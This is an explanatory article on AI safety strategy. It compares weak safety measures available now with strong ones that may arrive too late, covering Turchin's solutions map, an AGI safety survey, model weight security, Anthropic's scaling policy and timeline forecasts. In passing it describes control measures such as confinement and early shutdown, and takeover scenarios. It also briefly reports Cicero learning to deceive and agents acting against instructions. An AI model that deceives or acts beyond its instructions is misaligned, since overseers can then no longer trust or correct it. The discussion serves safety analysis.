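# Simple and Complex AI Safety Solutions: Weak Measures Available Now and Strong Ones That May Come Too Late

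## What are simple and complex solutions to AI safety?

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its proposals range from laws, shutdown procedures and limits on computing hardware to mathematical proofs that a system will keep to its goals. In 2015 Alexey Turchin, a Moscow-based writer on risks to human survival, divided these proposals into simple and complex solutions. A simple solution is a safety measure that people already know how to carry out and could begin now, given the will and the money. A complex solution depends on discoveries that nobody has yet made, so it can't be carried out until a substantial research programme succeeds.

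Turchin judged that most simple solutions are weak, and that complex ones could be much stronger but may not be ready in time. A solution's strength here is the share of catastrophic risk it removes if it is in place in time. If he was right on both counts, we may not have sufficient solutions in time, because the ones available now are too weak.

A solution is simple if people already know how to carry it out, and complex if it depends on something nobody yet knows how to do. Its length and how easy it is to understand don't matter. A thousand-page treaty is a simple solution if diplomats know how to write and enforce it, but a solution that depends on a one-line theorem is complex as long as nobody can prove the theorem.

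### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast it with "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, which does well in only one domain. They treat the two as separate kinds for convenience, without assuming that the boundary is sharp.

Superintelligence is further up the same scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy think an AGI could be dangerous without reaching that level. It could copy itself in large numbers, work faster than any person on a task with a deadline, or coordinate with its copies better than people coordinate with one another.

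They use "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An existential risk threatens human extinction. They are mainly concerned with AGIs that do harm even though their owners meant well.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The first difficulty is specifying what they intend. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine programmed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It might follow that instruction by altering people's brains so that their desires became very easy to satisfy, which almost nobody would want.

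### Turchin's map

In July 2015, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the article in which Turchin introduced his "AGI Safety Solutions Map", a chart of proposals for making AGI safe. He had set out to illustrate the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which had circulated since 2013. He took three categories from it: measures by society, external constraints on an AI, and constraints built into it. He added three of his own, for proposals that use AI to create safe AI, proposals that work on several levels at once, and general requirements that any theory of AI safety should meet.

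He then sorted the proposals into two classes. A simple solution is one "whose recipe we know today", such as "do not create any AI". A complex solution needs extensive research and complex mathematical models. He argued that simple solutions are easy to implement but mostly weak, while complex ones could be much stronger but are less likely to be worked out and implemented successfully in time.

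None of the claims follows from the definitions. Knowing the recipe for a measure means knowing what remains to be done, but not how much risk the measure would remove or how much money or political agreement it would take. Turchin's own example doesn't fit the pattern well. If every country and company refrained from building AGI, no AGI would exist to cause a catastrophe, so the measure hardly seems weak, and it would be difficult to get all of them to refrain. He did hedge his claims, applying them to "most" of the simple solutions and saying only that the complex ones "could potentially" be stronger. The claims are generalisations about a long list of proposals, so they have to be checked against each one.

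Whether a solution counts as simple also depends on the date, because successful research can turn a complex solution into a known recipe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, place it within the dominant approach to safety, and the earliest work they cite for it dates from 2017, two years after the map. Developers now have the recipe, but Sun and colleagues call such methods brittle and say that they struggle with unknown risks. Research can therefore produce a usable measure without producing a strong one.

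The textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, lists feasibility among the requirements for an alignment solution, meaning that the solution must be achievable with current or foreseeable technology and resources. This is a looser test than Turchin's, which requires the recipe to be known "today". A technique that works in the laboratory and needs two years of engineering would pass CeSIA's test but would not fit clearly into either of Turchin's two classes.

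The entries that Turchin describes in his article give an idea of the map's range:

- Do not create any AI: nobody builds the dangerous system in the first place.
- Restrict self-improvement: limit how far an AI can make itself more capable, much as operators regulate the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.
- Catch dangerous self-improvement at its start: switch the AI off while it is still too weak to hide that it is breaking its rules.
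- An AI constitution: write a large body of rules, beginning with existing law, and have a specialised AI look in advance for ways in which they could go wrong.
- "Philosophical landmines": confront a hostile AI with a problem that conceals an unsolvable one, so that it halts or crashes.
- Multi-layer protection: arrange several methods so that they guard the system from all sides.

Turchin's article labels only the ban as simple and names no example of a complex solution. Several of the other solutions would be hard to label because they mix the two. For example, lawyers could start drafting an AI constitution this week, but the proposal also includes a specialised checker, whose work Turchin compares to mathematical proof from the rules. The drafting is simple and the checker is complex, and the strength of the whole proposal depends heavily on the checker.

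Turchin acknowledged that catching an AI early, an idea he credited to the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, works only if the danger shows while the system is weak. Some goals become dangerous gradually, with scale: an AI that makes a thousand paperclips is harmless, one that makes a billion is dangerous, and one that makes 10<sup>20</sup> threatens human survival, though its goal never changes. He also warned that multi-layer protection does not work if every method in it is weak.

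Three years later, Turchin (2018) drew a similar contrast for all global risks. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* divides any prevention plan into steps: understand the risk, prepare, act with current technology, act with advanced technology, and reach a state in which catastrophe is almost impossible. Measures that use current technology, such as bans and video surveillance, start sooner, cost less and protect for longer, but their scope is limited and new technology can make them obsolete. Advanced measures would end most risks. To illustrate the range, Turchin cites a study he wrote with Brian Patrick Green on submarines as refuges from a global catastrophe, which counted eight stages with costs from one million to one hundred billion dollars and preparation times from 5 to 30 years.

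In this later version, the weak and strong measures are stages of a single plan, whereas in the map they looked like alternatives. The later version also adds a danger specific to the strong measure. Turchin observes that people could attempt to create a superintelligent AI that governs the world only once, because a failed version would prevent any successor and might cause human extinction. A complex solution could therefore arrive in time and still fail because it contains a mistake.

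### The survey behind the map

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wrote their survey to organise an already scattered literature. They cite more than 300 works and give a verdict on each group of proposals. Societal proposals include doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities and giving up AGI. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for instance by confining it. Internal constraints concern its design, including its goals, how it learns them, and whether anyone can prove it will keep them.

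Their discussion of integration bears directly on Turchin's distinction. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a legal order that both humans and AGIs would gain from upholding. People would then need AGIs to respect property rights and could worry less about what else the AGIs wanted. The proposal uses nothing new, since societies have long experience of property law. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that gains from trade protect the weaker party only as long as the stronger has no better use for the resources the weaker consumes. They quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but that this wage no longer paid for the horse's feed.

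Legal controls would therefore need strong enforcement against AGIs that never adopted cooperative values. Even if AGIs gained power slowly, they would eventually have too much for humans and narrow AI to enforce the laws alone. The enforcers would have to include AGIs that reliably share human values, and building those is the unsolved problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that work on safe AGI should come before work on integration. In Turchin's terms, this seemingly simple proposal depends on a complex solution.

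Much also depends on the takeoff, the period in which AGIs go from roughly human ability to far greater power. In a soft takeoff, this happens slowly enough for people to keep adjusting the systems and correcting errors. In a hard takeoff, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. A soft takeoff might let engineers solve ethical problems piece by piece, without a finished theory of human values. But many AGIs would then compete, and those least burdened with goals such as respect for human values might win. Ideally, safety solutions would work in either kind of takeoff.

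They end with the proposals they found most promising, five for the medium term and two for the long term.

| Proposal | Horizon | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of AGI research | Medium term | Needs worldwide cooperation; rivalry could lead to an arms race |
| Merging with machines, including copying human minds into computers | Medium term | AGI may arrive first; probably not sufficient alone |
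| Confinement of AGIs | Medium term | Unsafe to rely on against a superhuman intelligence |
| Oracle AI, which only answers questions | Medium term | Every successful project would have to adopt it |
| Motivational weaknesses, such as goals that are easy to satisfy | Medium term | Competition gives developers a reason to loosen or remove them |
| Value learning, in which an AGI works out what people value | Long term | May prove intractable or impossible to formalise |
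| Human-like architectures | Long term | Hard to copy closely enough; more efficient designs may win |

They also consider formal verification, mathematical proof that a system has a given property, an important tool whichever approach developers choose. They call it the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, but warn that it can mislead. Attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that did not match how the protocols worked in practice. For an AGI, the corresponding task would be to prove that a change to its code preserves its respect for human values, which first requires a formal statement of those values. The authors concede that such a proof might be impossible.

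Sotala and Yampolskiy write that AGI confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses could help a cautious team but "are not solutions to the problem of AGI risk", because they do not stop others from building an unsafe AGI and cannot guarantee the safety of a sufficiently intelligent one. One advantage of external constraints that take little effort is that even teams that doubt the danger might adopt them. Sotala and Yampolskiy favour funding more research into safe AGI as the primary solution.

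Turchin's view of which measures are weak and which might be strong comes close to this verdict. The agreement is weak evidence that the view is correct, because the two opinions are not independent. Turchin based his map on the survey, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thank him for commenting on their paper. Both works are best read as informed judgments from around 2015, since neither measures how much risk any proposal removes and both appeared before the large language models on which developers now try safety measures.

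### Distinctions that resemble it

The survey divides measures into medium-term and long-term by when they would take effect, whereas Turchin divides them into simple and complex by what is missing before anyone can begin. The groupings overlap, since value learning is both long-term and complex, but the survey also lists copying a human mind into a computer as medium-term, although nobody knows how to do it. Regulation is simple in Turchin's sense because governments already know how to pass laws and negotiate treaties, but it can still take decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to the slow progress of nuclear disarmament and climate agreements. They also report a warning from Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt that states might need a technological shock, an "AGI Sputnik", before they agree to regulate, and that full AGI might follow that shock before negotiators could conclude a treaty.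 Simple solutions can therefore also come too late, because of political delays that more research would not necessarily shorten.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) classify solutions by their reach. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* calls a solution local if it affects only one AI, and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. It sorts global solutions into four groups: no AI, because a ban or something else prevents it; one AI, which stops others from appearing; many AIs, which police each other; and humans who become part of the AI. It counts most of the proposals in the 2015 survey as local.

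Both global and local solutions can be simple or complex. A worldwide ban is a simple global solution because we already know what it involves, although Turchin and colleagues note that it would be difficult to enforce in a divided world. A first superintelligence that safely prevents all others would be a complex global solution. Local solutions include a company restricting what its own model may do, which is simple, and a company solving value learning for its own AGI, which is complex.

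The last of these cases shows why a solution's strength depends partly on its reach. Suppose the research succeeds on time at one laboratory, so that its AGI is safe but its competitors' AGIs are not. Turchin and colleagues hold that a local solution cannot by itself determine the course of history, because other AIs may appear with different properties. The solution also needs a way to spread, such as an international agreement or a first AI that becomes the only global power. Sotala and Yampolskiy had earlier made much the same point: a proposal must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. A complex solution can therefore work well technically but have little effect if there is no simple measure to spread it.

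More recently, Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, distinguished "Make AI Safe" from "Make Safe AI". To "Make AI Safe", developers build a capable model and then add safety through further training, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and guardrails on what the model may do. To "Make Safe AI", they design the system to be safe from the outset, for example with formal guarantees or by building "Tool AI" that forms no goals of its own. Sun and colleagues find the added safeguards reactive and expensive, but they also find that safe designs often fall short in open-ended environments where nobody can foresee every new risk.

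Added safeguards are often simple solutions and safe designs are often complex ones, so the two distinctions look alike. But some safe designs are simple, such as the narrow programs without goals of their own that engineers have built for decades, which are safe by design to a considerable degree. Safeguards can also be complex. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained model's internal circuits compute, could help people intervene in existing models, but it is still a research programme. The line between safeguards and safe designs isn't firm in the paper itself, where Sun and colleagues name training on human feedback as an example of "Make AI Safe" and then place it on the lowest of their five levels of "Make Safe AI", which run from approximate alignment to provable guarantees.

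Their own proposal, "safe-by-coevolution", aims for safety by design but is, for now, a complex solution. It has the form of a mathematical induction. Developers start with a system that is verifiably within a safety margin and make sure that each upgrade of a safe system yields another safe system, so that safety keeps pace with capability. If a system does leave the margin, they halt it, redefine the margin and restart from a newly verified checkpoint. The logic is sound if both premises hold, but each is a research problem. Somebody has to verify the starting system and show that an upgrade cannot take it outside the margin without the tests detecting it. Halting and restarting are also of little use after an irreversible failure, which the authors acknowledge is possible.

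## Is a measure with a known recipe always easy, and always weak?

No. Whether people know a method, whether governments and companies could carry it out, and how much risk it would remove are three separate questions, and real proposals combine the answers in several ways:

| Do people know the method? | Could they carry it out? | How strong is it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Weak | Filtering harmful material out of training data |
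| Yes | Yes | Strong only if alignment is easy | Training on human feedback |
| Yes | With great difficulty | Strong while everyone keeps to it | A worldwide ban on building AGI |
| Yes | With difficulty | Weak | One company halting while its rivals continue |
| No | Yes, once somebody finds it | Strong if it works | Interpretability that reliably detects deception |
| No | With great difficulty | Strong if it works | A "pivotal act", in which an aligned AGI stops anyone from building an unaligned one |

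Filtering training data is the kind of measure Turchin had in mind. The CeSIA chapter *AGI Safety* reports that Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned to deceive even though its developers had filtered its data.

No example in the table is known, practicable and certain to be strong, which is what we should expect of any list of proposals. If a measure were all three, developers would probably have adopted it already, and nobody would still be proposing it. The known measures that remain on the list will therefore mostly be either weak or hard to carry out, though there will be exceptions, because institutions do neglect some easy and effective measures. Complex solutions are selected in a similar way. Researchers rarely spend years on a method unless they hope it will be strong, but they can't know whether it is until they have it. Some of the pattern that Turchin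 noticed may come from how proposals get onto such lists.

### A ban on building AI

Turchin's example, a ban, needs agreement rather than a new theory of alignment, but a much smaller request has already failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Lawfare attributes this to incentives, since each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, and none could be confident that the others would stop. A ban would also need a way to verify compliance.

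A ban would need the agreement of some people who don't want one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

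The strength of a ban also depends on how long and how widely it holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that all the powerful actors holding back together would only postpone the problem. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. He estimated that two years after the leading actor gained the capability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He thinks removing the time limit would require halting both hardware and software progress worldwide.

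His two-year figure is a guess. But if the general point is right, a ban on today's leading developers would be strong at first and then weaken. A ban that stayed strong would also have to cover chip design and published research, which would be much harder to agree on. Even the weaker ban could be worth having if people used the delay well.

### Hard to find, simple once found

Turchin expected the strong solutions to need complex mathematical models, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks alignment is extremely difficult, but that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing "all of the simple ideas that actually work robustly in practice", would probably let us build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to activation functions in neural networks.

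A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total to produce its output. To train the network, an algorithm works backwards from the error at the last layer and calculates how to adjust the weights in each earlier layer. At every layer it multiplies its correction signal, the gradient, by the slope of the activation function.

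For the first decades of the field, most networks used sigmoid functions. The standard one is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which maps any input to a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is at most 1/4, so over ten layers the slopes alone shrink the gradient to at most (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about a millionth of its original size. Large weights can offset some of this, but the early layers of a deep sigmoid network tend to learn very slowly.

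The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0), which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive x, so the gradient passes through at full size. ReLU is simpler than the sigmoid and works much better in deep networks, but, as Yudkowsky notes, people took decades to discover, validate and popularise it. Kunihiko Fukushima used the function in a network model in 1969, and it became standard only in the early 2010s. Anyone could have written it down, but it took a long time to learn that it was the one to use out of all the functions people might have tried.

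ReLU is a simple function, but it was hard to discover. A method's complexity mainly affects how widely it is adopted after its discovery. Any lab could switch to ReLU by changing a line of code. An equally simple alignment method would have a low "alignment tax", the extra cost and effort of making a system aligned, so competitors would have little reason to refuse it. A method that took a thousand specialists to apply might never spread beyond the company that invented it.

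ReLU shows that a strong method can be simple, but we can't infer from it how often to expect that. Many hard problems have turned out to have long solutions, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to more than a hundred pages. The comparison is also limited because researchers could try one activation function after another, and a network that failed to learn wasted only some time and computing. Yudkowsky's main worry about alignment is that people won't get this kind of practice. They can experiment on weaker systems, but he thinks the method has to work on the "first critical try" with a system capable of killing everyone.

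### Complexity by degrees: protecting model weights

So far, a recipe has been either known or unknown. Computer security shows how much lies between. The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and set out five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

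- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same agencies.

A company can reach the lower levels largely by applying established security practice thoroughly, but RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from the national security community. This is partly because developers earn money by letting customers use their models online, so they can't simply keep the weights offline. SecurityWeek highlighted RAND's conclusion that nobody could feasibly protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

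RAND describes the classes of attacker behind these levels as thresholds along a continuum. How much of the recipe is missing is also a matter of degree. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said he didn't think securing weights required solving any new fundamental problems in science. If he was right, the work left for SL5 was engineering, since people had a fair idea of what they needed but had not designed, built and tested it. Value learning is further from a recipe, because nobody can yet state formally what the finished system should do.

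SL5 has moved closer to having a recipe since 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a national programme to reach it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a task force that brought together more than 50 participants, including AI labs, chip providers and data centre operators, to write a technical roadmap and standard. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of security gaps. A month later RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities with strictly separated systems, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols for communication between the parts.

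SL5 went from impossible to having a detailed design in a little over two years. The design is for inference, or running models that developers have already trained. Companies would still have to protect training and build the facilities, which they must plan years in advance. So a solution can stop being complex and still take a long time. SL5 would also be strong against only one part of the problem, since a developer can guard its weights perfectly and still run a misaligned model itself.

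### A pause that Anthropic could not promise alone

A company that wants to stop training a model already knows how to do it. In 2023 Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on this measure. If its models reached certain levels of capability, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presents this as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company has safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

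Anthropic changed the commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding safeguards are among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The same sentence also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as the latest version on 2 December 2026.

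Anthropic mainly argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons. The company had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade others to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Finally, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment of SL5 to argue that a single company might be unable to put some of the safeguards for later models in place.

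This last reason shows how a simple measure can depend on a complex one. A company that promises to stop until its safeguards are ready gives up little if they will be ready next month. If the safeguards need years of research and a government's help, the company has promised to stop for years, and it can't say how many.

The remaining commitments are conditional. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous case. For other situations, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider"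 pausing.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, treats this as a commitment to pause. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

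Anthropic has still paused since then. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training after their agents took real-world actions against instructions. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). So a company can pause alone for some weeks, but Anthropic found it could not promise to pause alone for as long as safety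 required.

### Strength depends on how hard alignment is

It is hard to judge whether a known method is weak without knowing how difficult the problem is. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people or give it the right values, so we should not build one.

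Sammy Martin divided the same range more finely in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is one possibility for how hard alignment is, and Martin describes it by the techniques that would be enough if it were true.

| Level | What would be enough | Do people know how to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no special effort at alignment | Yes |
| 2 | Training on human feedback in a wide range of situations | Yes |
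| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems that follow written principles | Yes |
| 4–5 | Using AI to help people supervise work they can't check unaided, and to improve the methods for doing so | In part |
| 6–7 | Interpretability that reliably detects deception, or experiments on dangerous systems to learn how misalignment arises | No |
| 8–10 | A fundamentally new approach; at the top of the scale, nothing | No |

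The same training on human feedback would therefore nearly solve the problem at level 2 but help only a little at level 7. Yudkowsky's view belongs near the top of the scale. He would count an AGI as a success if it did some enormous and useful task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people, and he thinks present techniques are not on course to achieve even that.

However, the probability that a method will be sufficient is a poor guide to how much risk it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without training on human feedback, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if alignment is easy and 90% if it is hard, or 50% overall. If the training removes all of the risk in the easy case and none in the hard case, the overall chance falls to 45%. The method had an even chance of being sufficient, but it removed only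 a tenth of the overall risk because it works only in the case where the risk was already lower. This supports Turchin's view that most known measures are weak, at least for technical methods of this kind.

It doesn't apply to a ban, which would work equally well at every level because people who don't build AGI don't need to align it. At level 10, a ban would be the only measure that worked. Anthropic accepted much the same conclusion in 2023, when it said that if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, its role would be to raise the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

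That evidence might not arrive in time. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until someone had built very powerful systems. If today's methods keep working on today's models, that rules out some of the ways alignment could have been hard, but it can't show that the same methods will be strong enough for later models.

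## Why might the strong solutions come too late?

Turchin's worry is that the research behind a strong solution may take longer than the development of the AI that needs it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong solutions need long research.
2. Dangerous AI, meaning AI able to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, may arrive before researchers finish.
3. A solution that arrives after dangerous AI is worth little.
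4. Therefore, a weak measure available now can be worth more than a strong one that is still years away.

The conclusion is only that a weak measure *can* be worth more than a strong one. If dangerous AI were a century away, research that takes ten years would easily finish in time. Whether the weak measure is worth more depends on how long the research takes, how soon the AI arrives and how much a late solution would still help.

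### Serial time

A larger budget can't always shorten research, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. The calendar time this takes is called serial time. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a toy model to explain why serial time matters.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at once. The other 100 form four long pieces that take 25 years each. Forty people could do everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones. Four thousand people would also need 25 years, because extra staff can't speed up the long pieces.

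Soares then supposes that AGI is 26 years off, which leaves one year to spare. If somebody's work brings AGI forward by two years, nobody can finish the long pieces in time, even if the same work completes all 900 years of work in the short ones. He was replying to researchers who make AI more capable and justify this by saying it advances alignment even more.

Soares expects parts of alignment research to take a long time because they can't progress without the right concepts. He doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity without years of rethinking by a single person. Fields also tend to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join. Observing how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide among many people, and he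 places much current alignment work between these two kinds of research.

One commenter objected that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering work can be divided among many people, and cited the rapid technological progress of wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, though huge numbers of engineers could help once someone found the right framework. Both could be right about different solutions, since many engineers were able to share the work of protecting model weights, but value learning still lacks a framework.

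Soares made up his figures to show how the constraint works, so we can't use them to estimate how long real research will take. They do show that the number of researchers is a poor measure of how close a solution is.

### Will the research finish first?

A simple model shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that the research succeeds after a random wait averaging r years, and that dangerous AI arrives after a separate random wait averaging d years. Suppose also that neither becomes more likely as time passes: in every year that the research has not yet succeeded, it has the same chance of succeeding, and likewise for the arrival of AI. The research then succeeds at a rate of 1/r per year and AI arrives at a rate of 1/d. The chance that the research comes first is its share of the combined rate:

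(1/r) / (1/r + 1/d) = d/(r + d)

With r = 10 and d = 3, this is 3/13, or 23%.

Serial time makes the odds worse. Suppose that the research can't possibly succeed in its first two years and takes another ten on average after that. The chance that AI stays away for those two years is e<sup>−2/3</sup>, or 51%. If it does, the race starts afresh with the same 23% chance as before, so the overall chance is 12%. (If the two years are part of the ten-year average instead of an addition to it, the chance is 14%.)

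A complex solution with a strength of 0.95 has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.23, or 0.22. A simple solution with a strength of only 0.30 but a 95% chance of being in place has a higher expected value, 0.285. The next table shows how this comparison depends on d, with r still at ten years.

| Average wait for dangerous AI | Chance that research is first | Value of the complex solution | Its value with a two-year minimum | Value of the simple solution |
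|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.285 |
| 3 years | 23% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.285 |
| 5 years | 33% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.285 |
| 10 years | 50% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.285 |
| 20 years | 67% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.285 |

The two solutions are equal when d is about 4.3 years, or 6.8 years with the two-year minimum. If d stays at three years and there is no minimum, they are equal when the research takes seven years on average instead of ten. The complex solution is also better if the simple one's strength is below 0.23, or if the chance of having the simple one in place falls below 73%, which could easily happen if it needs a treaty.

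Raising the complex solution's strength from 0.95 to a perfect 1 would increase its value to only 0.23. The result depends most on the ratio of r to d, the strength of the simple measure, and the assumption that a late solution is worth nothing.

Two other assumptions are questionable. The model assumes the research could succeed early by luck, with about a 10% chance in the first year. If the research instead took exactly ten years and AI exactly three, AI would always come first. The model also treats the two waits as independent, but better AI might speed up the research, and some safety research might speed up AI.

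### When might dangerous AI arrive?

Several forecasts from November 2026 suggest that three years is not too short an estimate for d. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%.

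If the AI in the second forecast counts as dangerous, a 35% chance by the end of 2027 corresponds in the model to a d of about 2.6 years, and a 65% chance to about 1.1 years. Research that takes ten years on average would then finish first only 10% to 21% of the time.

The biggest influence on the update was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods draw on much of the same recent evidence, so their agreement supports the dates less than it seems to.

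The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred in November. They haven't determined why the model was wrong, and they warn that the November update, which they published in a hurry, may contain errors.

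Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback and runs the Alignment Research Center, spoke about the risk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He did not give a probability. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports him saying that whether people put the chance at 5%, 50% or 90%, it is plausible enough to prepare for. His statement supports a short d but does not fix its value.

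The third piece of evidence concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures the model's prediction errors, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

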